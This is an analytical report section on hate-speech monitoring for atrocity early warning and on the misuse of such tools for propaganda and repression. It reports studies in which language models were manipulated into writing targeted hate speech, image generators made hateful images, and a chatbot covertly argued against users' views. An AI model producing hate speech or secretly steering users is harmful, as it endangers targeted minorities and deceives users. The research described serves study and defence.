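These figures measure Facebook's response to posts that one organization considered serious, not the accuracy of warnings about violence. The organization's staff found the posts through keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, so the sample isn't representative. They also reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the results, so Facebook's response to the most urgent cases could have been better or worse than these figures suggest.

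### Newer systems

UN agencies have tried to connect monitoring more closely to a response. UNDP's *PBF Project Progress Report* (2023) covers a joint project with the UN human rights office on early warning of hate speech before Kenya's 2022 election. Code for Africa's *Online Election Monitoring in Kenya* (2022) describes how monitors would find hate speech and false rumours, while a network of more than 3,000 people with small social media followings helped spread corrections. This project therefore had people ready to respond, unlike Umati, which had to improvise its campaign after seeing the danger rise.

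The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, has built a web application that tracks hateful posts about displaced people almost in real time and alerts staff when it identifies a crisis. It cost about $155,000, according to UNHCR's *Monitoring hate speech with data-driven alert system*. Its model classifies posts in English, so it could miss abuse in the languages spoken around many refugee camps.

In May 2026 the early warning body of IGAD, a group of East African states, helped Ethiopia set up a platform for government agencies, civil society groups and the media to monitor hate speech together and coordinate their responses. allAfrica (2026) quotes officials who hope to act before online threats become violent, but its report does not describe the software or how anyone will judge the results.

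Better language models could make all of this work cheaper and extend it to more languages. But no published evaluation appears to count any such system's hits, misses and false alarms before mass atrocities, or to measure its usual lead time. Projects more often report how many posts they collected, which doesn't show whether the work helped anyone.

### Lost data

To evaluate a warning system, researchers need comparable data from before and after each warning, and social media companies control most of it. CARD's *Social Media Health Report in Ethiopia, Feb-MAR 2021* (2021) relied partly on CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public Facebook posts were spreading. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, so a team that had built its index on it could not continue the series.

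Deleted posts cause a similar problem. A team that collected Human Rights Myanmar's Facebook sample a month later would have found only 100 of the 232 posts. Changes to a company's rules can also distort the count, as Twitter's may have done in the Los Angeles study. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would remove fewer posts automatically, and its global removals for hateful conduct and incitement then fell sharply. A rise in visible hate in Myanmar after that date could therefore come from the new policy rather than from more hateful posting. Meta doesn't publish figures by country, so outsiders can't correct for the change.

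Monitors can reduce these problems by saving posts as soon as they find them, following a fixed set of accounts, and recording radio broadcasts themselves, but they would still miss private messages. The funding they need to continue between crises is also hard to maintain. Much of the monitoring in Myanmar ended after the 2021 coup, as organizations closed and funding declined.

### Speakers who adapt

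People who know they are being monitored can also move elsewhere, besides inventing coded terms. *Kenyan Authorities in the Dock Over Hate Speech* reports that Kenya's newspapers and broadcasters became much stricter about hate speech after 2007, and that Umati's team thought this had pushed extremists onto the internet. A project that monitored only radio and newspapers would have recorded a drop in hate speech, even if the speech had moved online.

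The projects' findings also depended on which platforms they monitored. More than 83 per cent of the statements Umati collected came from Facebook and fewer than 5 per cent from Twitter. On Twitter, other Kenyans ridiculed users who posted hateful remarks until some withdrew them or closed their accounts. In Myanmar, explicit calls for violence were extremely rare in Human Rights Myanmar's Facebook sample but more common on Telegram and TikTok. Facebook's moderation may have pushed such calls to other platforms, though the platforms also attract different users.

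Publishing a lexicon helps moderators and researchers, but propagandists can also use it to learn which words to avoid. Monitors could publish older terms and keep the newest ones private until they have studied them. That would make it harder for outsiders to check the monitors' work, so an independent reviewer would need access to the full list.

### Prevention that looks like a false alarm

Suppose a team gives ten warnings, and mass killing would follow four of them if nobody responded. If the response prevents two of those killings, only two warnings will appear correct, and the system's measured precision will be 20 per cent instead of 40. A much worse system would get the same score if it gave ten warnings, two were correct, and nobody acted on any of them.

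Kenya's 2013 election could be such a case, but the outcome alone can't show whether the warning was a success or a false alarm. Whenever no violence follows a warning, supporters of any warning system could claim that the warning prevented it. A team can limit this problem by recording how people respond to each alarm and by writing down in advance what it expects to happen, where and by when. It could also test the software on old posts, with the dates hidden, from crises in which nobody received a warning.

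### Is political response the real obstacle?

Events in Sudan strongly support the view that governments need the will to act more than better forecasts. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the militia that had begun killing non-Arab civilians in Darfur in 2023, besieged the city of El Fasher from the spring of 2024. In June 2024 the UN Security Council passed a resolution demanding that the RSF end the siege. The RSF took the city in October 2025 and killed large numbers of civilians. By then, governments had known the likely perpetrators, the likely victims and the place for 16 months. An index of dehumanizing speech would have added little to what they knew.

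Supporters of better monitoring reply that officials can do more with a warning about a particular place and group than with a general statement that a country is at risk. El Fasher shows that even a highly specific warning is not enough when a response would require troops or serious pressure on an armed group and its foreign backers. In Myanmar, even measures that needed no soldiers, such as hiring more Burmese speakers, came too late. Facebook did not act against the generals until the day the UN mission published its findings, after a critical hearing in the US Congress, so public pressure may have mattered more than new information.

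The reply is more convincing where someone nearby can act without waiting for a foreign government. Umati's form recorded the place and event that a threat mentioned, so a local peace group could have used that information to decide which rumour to challenge or whom to warn. Speech monitoring is therefore most likely to help in places that don't already have the world's attention and where people have agreed beforehand how to respond to an alert. In a crisis like Sudan's, helping civilians who were trying to leave would probably have done more good than another forecast.

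## Use of the same tools for propaganda and repression

Most of the people who ran the monitoring projects described so far wanted to prevent violence, but propagandists and governments can use the same tools to provoke or repress people. Structural models raise this problem much less, because they use country-level data, such as infant mortality rates, which can't be used to identify whom to provoke.

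A good monitoring system records which groups people attack, which messages spread and who responds to them. The same information that helps a peace group decide which rumour to answer first and which neighbourhood to visit can show a propagandist which minority already has enemies and which audience is most receptive. Geeth Sooriyapura, a Sri Lankan who ran Facebook pages of anti-migrant content for British readers, told reporters that he targets "old people … because they are the ones who don't like immigrants", according to DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026). Better data on audiences would make such targeting easier. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) used Brandwatch, a commercial monitoring tool, to measure the reach of a Sri Lankan network from the same investigation. People who run such networks could presumably buy the same tool.

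### Poor detection and easy generation in Ethiopia

Language models can both detect and write hate speech. Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *AI models for detecting and generating hate speech*, examined both abilities in Ethiopia. They conclude that the models detect hate speech less well in Amharic, Afaan Oromo and Tigrinya than in English, and that people can easily manipulate the models into producing it. Their conference paper, *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (2025), describes the tests.

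The researchers collected TikTok and YouTube comments on videos by Ethiopian public figures who often face abuse, and annotators who knew the languages labelled them. The researchers tested ten models on 1,000 comments in each language, half of them hateful, and on another 1,000 that mixed English with a local language. Each model received a definition of hate speech and six labelled examples. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

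| Language | Best accuracy of any model | Share of hateful comments GPT-4o caught |
|---|---|---|
| Afaan Oromo | 53.9% | 8.0% |
| Amharic | 53.9% | 21.4% |
| Tigrinya | 50.0% | 31.8% |
| English mixed with a local language | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| English | 90.5% | 86.4% |

In the three Ethiopian languages, no model did much better than guessing. Mistral-7B had the highest F1 score in Amharic, 0.67, but only because it labeled 986 of the 1,000 comments hateful. GPT-4o missed most of the hateful comments.

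The exact figures may be unreliable, because the results for DeepSeek-7B and Llama 3-12B are identical in Tigrinya and English and swapped between Amharic and Afaan Oromo, which looks like a copying error. Most of the models were also small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Models trained on Amharic tweets have done much better in Amharic. But Chala (2026) found that the most widely used general classifier can't process Amharic or Afaan Oromo at all. Given English translations, it detected only about a tenth of the hate speech. Locally oriented classifiers did far better in Amharic but failed in Afaan Oromo.

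In the other half of their study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked five models to write hate speech about people with particular identities, such as women from one ethnic group. Mistral-7B, Qwen-1.8B and DeepSeek-7B complied at once, while GPT-4o and Llama 3-8B complied after brief resistance.

The requests were all in English, a language in which the models also detected hate speech well, so the paper doesn't establish that a model can attack people in a language in which it can't detect attacks. These models might have done poorly if asked for fluent abuse in Tigrinya, for example. The paper also gives only a yes or no for each model, so it's unclear how often each would refuse.

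The researchers recommend changes to Ethiopia's AI policy, including better support for local languages, measures against misuse, media literacy training and more attention to the overlap with hate speech rules. The last change could do harm as well as good, because Ethiopian police have used those rules against journalists.

Image generators are easy to misuse too. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested current systems with requests for hateful scenes in which animals or toy characters represented Jews, Muslims, Black people or Asians. Of 14,250 planned requests, 88 per cent produced hateful images. GPT-5.5, the best of five detectors, caught 73.9 per cent of a large sample of these images. A detector the team trained on such images did much better, with an F1 score of 0.979. But developers can train a detector for a new style of propaganda only after someone has noticed it.

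### How far a conversation moves opinions

Cheap propaganda is dangerous only if it affects the people who see it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with a language model that argued for a set position, and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, one version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.5. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

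Personal targeting made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no targeting method added more than one point. Some models received the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and others also used details such as age and party. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped more, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

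Other research on personal targeting has produced conflicting results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one experiment in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects. It notes that this research has mostly used American and British participants.

These experiments test whether a model can word a message more effectively for a particular person. Sooriyapura instead chose an audience that already agreed with him. Monitoring data would mostly help with choosing an audience, so the small effect of personalization is only limited reassurance.

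A chatbot can also persuade people only if they discuss the subject with it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In the covert group, 40 per cent never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt such conversations.

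In a crisis, secretly biased chatbots might have many more chances to spread propaganda, since frightened people are likely to ask about the group they fear. Radio and video can spread it without anyone first raising the subject. The experiment is therefore reassuring about secretly biased chatbots, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the effect a feed full of propaganda could have.

Persuasive models can also reduce hostility. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans became less hostile towards the other party after talking to a chatbot that represented it, in one experiment for just ten minutes. Peacebuilders could try something similar between ethnic groups, although it would be much harder in a country close to civil war.

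### From opinions to violence

None of these experiments measured hostility towards an ethnic group, let alone violence. The best evidence that a model can get people to act comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). It reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

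However, the models and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other. The researchers could have missed a moderate link, because the experiments had only 15 and 8 combinations of model and strategy to compare. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

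If violence works in a similar way, propaganda is most dangerous when it gets people who already hate a group to act. This resembles the difference between persuasion and coordination in RTLM's broadcasts. But signing a petition takes a minute and hurts nobody, so we can't infer from the experiments how many more people would join an attack. A small average change in opinion could still matter if the people affected included a few who were already close to violence, and a survey average would not reveal them.

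Propaganda may also work without changing anyone's opinion if, as Luft argues, it makes hatred look like the common view. A few operators with many fake accounts could create that impression. Experiments on private conversations don't measure this effect.

### AI-made campaigns against Muslims and migrants

Researchers have documented AI-made propaganda in some detail in India, which is near the top of the Early Warning Project's ranking. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025) identifies 1,326 anti-Muslim images and videos that 297 accounts posted between May 2023 and May 2025. Some showed Muslims as snakes wearing skullcaps. Others used the style of animated films, which made violence look harmless or funny. Only one of the 187 posts reported to the platforms had been removed by the time the study was published.

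The report counts 27.3 million engagements with the posts, but 24.5 million of these are views, almost all on X. Likes, comments and shares add up to about 2.8 million. The researchers chose accounts with large followings and a record of hateful posts, so these figures don't measure how common such images are in India. Hindu nationalist news outlets such as OpIndia also produced and spread AI images, which may matter more than the view counts because readers are more likely to trust a news outlet than an anonymous account.

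BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, reported that posts with AI images drew more than three times as many comments and views as regular posts. The images may not fully explain the difference, since people might use them mostly for subjects that already attract attention.

Some campaigns aimed at Britain seem to exist only to make money. The Sri Lankan network in ISD's study had 128 Facebook pages and groups with a combined 1.6 million followers, though some people may have followed several. Its ten most viewed posts had 45 million views in total. Not all of them were AI-made, and the most popular showed a real anti-migrant rally. The most popular AI image, of soldiers at the cliffs of Dover, received 123,000 likes. Other posts called Islam "a cancer". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a devout Muslim in Pakistan who earned about $1,500 a month from one page of AI-made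 anti-Muslim videos for British viewers. He also ran accounts that shared verses from the Quran. According to the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror (2026), the BBC traced similar accounts to Vietnam, the Maldives and several other countries. Some of their videos showed the British Parliament enforcing sharia law.

These operators could also mislead forecasters. Most of the pages in ISD's study appeared or changed their subject between April and September 2025. A program that counted hostile posts on pages with British names might have recorded a rise in British hatred, when part of the increase came from people in Sri Lanka posting for money. Counting accounts instead of posts would not solve the problem, because one operator can run dozens. Monitors would need to check whether people in the country being monitored were repeating the message.

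The investigations measured reach but not effects on violence. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate notes that after the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024, people used AI-made images to stoke unrest, based on false claims about the attacker's identity. Even in that case, it's hard to tell how much the images added to the effect of the false claims. Researchers could study this using internet outages, and Müller and Schwarz used a similar method in Germany, but they would have to separate the effect of AI-made posts from that of everything else an outage blocks.

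### Hate speech laws against journalists

Governments can misuse monitoring without spreading any propaganda. Ethiopia's 2020 hate speech law has such broad definitions that police have used it to investigate journalists on vague allegations, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The Committee to Protect Journalists reports that police arrested Muhyidin Abdullahi Omar, an editor at a state-owned media agency. Prosecutors charged him over two Facebook posts that alleged mismanagement at a mosque and corruption in the regional attorney general's office. Neither allegation sounds much like hate speech, but he could face up to three years in prison under the hate speech law and another three for defamation.

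Ethiopia's media regulator monitors hate speech and also punishes journalists. In October 2025 it suspended nine correspondents of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, citing the media and hate speech laws. According to CIVICUS Monitor, an amendment in April 2025 had significantly expanded the regulator's powers. Human Rights Watch says the prime minister appoints the regulator's director general, and that changes to the law removed civil society and media groups from its board.

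The Ethiopian Media Authority, the country's media regulator, reported in *The Institute provided training to experts of the authority* (2023) that its staff received training in AI monitoring of hate speech in December 2023. In the spring of 2026, the authority announced that it would use AI to tighten its monitoring. Getu (2026), a commentator who supports monitoring if it is lawful and impartial, points out that the law gives the authority this responsibility.

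There is no evidence here that software led police to any of these journalists, whose work was public. AI would matter more for people the police have never heard of, because it could check far more posts than officers could read.

According to allAfrica, Ethiopia's new national monitoring platform includes government agencies and covers both hate speech and disinformation, with a particular focus on elections. Monitoring that could help protect threatened communities could also help officials identify critics just before a vote.

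Arrests can also deprive forecasters of evidence, because people who fear arrest may stop posting about killings. On 8 June 2026, authorities detained the journalist Salsawit Baynesagn at her home in Addis Ababa. Her family suspects a link to videos she had posted about killings of Orthodox Christians in the Oromia region, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Ethiopian journalist Salsawit Baynesagn detained without charge* (2026).

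### Warning systems aimed at a minority

Governments can also use the term "early warning" for surveillance of a minority. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a "warning model". The model would have compared transport bookings with police records to track the movements of "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Another user asked for plans for a tool that would scan six social media platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. OpenAI banned both users but could not confirm that anyone had built or used either system.

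A ban by one company is a weak obstacle to repressive monitoring. OpenAI's report *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who had ChatGPT write sales pitches for monitoring tools that ran on other companies' models. Much the same software can also be used to find either "extremist speech" or hate speech, and whoever labels the training examples decides which one it looks for.

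Companies' own rules may also penalize some groups more than others. *How Hate Frames Target Marginalized Communities and Police Dissent* (Khan, 2026), an opinion piece, cites Meta employees who said in 2024 that automated systems removed permitted posts in Arabic while flagging almost nothing in Hebrew. Errors like these would distort a forecast, because an index built on Meta's flags would make Arabic speakers look like the main source of hatred.

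Wrong flags do much more harm when police act on individual posts than when forecasters use totals, which can be corrected for errors. In the earlier example of a country with a million posts a week, if police used the flags to make arrests, most of the people they arrested would have posted nothing dehumanizing.

### What safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is to publish totals instead of names or posts. A development version of ADDO's *Ethiopia Election Monitoring Dashboard* shows that the software scanned 30,204 posts and found 70,690 matches with a list of 1,335 terms. These totals keep speakers anonymous but also prevent anyone from checking the figures. An average of more than two matches per post could mean that the list contains many ordinary words, or that the team started with unusually abusive posts.

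Removing speakers' names makes warnings less accurate because it hides which threats came from people in power. A reasonable compromise would be to name senior officials and commanders and report everyone else only in totals. Very small totals would also have to stay private, since a count of three hostile posts from one village might identify their writers. That would leave outsiders with little information about small places and languages with few speakers.

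Publishing only totals protects individuals better than it protects groups. A map of where people are most hostile to a minority could still help a propagandist decide where to campaign. Teams could give such maps only to vetted researchers and aid workers, but then fewer people could find mistakes, and local groups able to act on a warning might not get it. Ibrahim and colleagues kept no information that could identify the people who wrote their comments, and withheld the dataset because of the platforms' terms. Both choices protect users, but without the dataset, outsiders can't sort out the duplicated results.

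Delaying publication by several months would stop propagandists from using the data to follow public reaction week by week, but the data would then come too late to warn of an attack hours or days away. A team could send urgent alerts privately and publish them later, though the public would have to trust its work until then. The team could also leave a dated, sealed copy of each alert with an outside organization, so reviewers could later check what it had predicted.

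Local oversight should improve accuracy. For *AfriHate* (2025), native speakers labelled posts in 15 languages used in Africa, including Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. But in a civil war, local reviewers may support one side, and the government can threaten them or, as in Ethiopia, remove independent groups from a board. An oversight body would be harder for one side or the government to control if it included members of several threatened groups, some of them living abroad. Such a body would also take longer to agree on whether an ambiguous post was dangerous.

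### What a hostile government already knows

A government with strong security services would probably learn little from published totals. An article strongly critical of the Ethiopian government, carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, alleges that Ethiopian agencies already track calls, text messages and social media in real time. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told CNN, in a story carried by KRDO, that China was monitoring its population long before current AI. He thought officials there hoped AI would help them "get a little bit better".

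Such governments could gain more from the software than from the data. A classifier that worked well in Afaan Oromo could find threats against Oromo people, but police could also use it to search for Oromo critics of the government. Current tools fail in that language, which leaves its speakers less protected from online hate but also harder to surveil automatically. A foreign-funded monitoring project could also make arrests for criticism look like conflict prevention.

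Militias, weak governments and foreign propagandists don't have police files or phone records on a whole population, so data about audiences would be more useful to them. Monitoring teams can publish national and regional totals with fairly little risk, but they should be much more careful with data on which messages appeal to which audiences. Where police arrest people for criticizing officials, teams should also keep their classifiers and individual posts from the government, even if that means working without official support.
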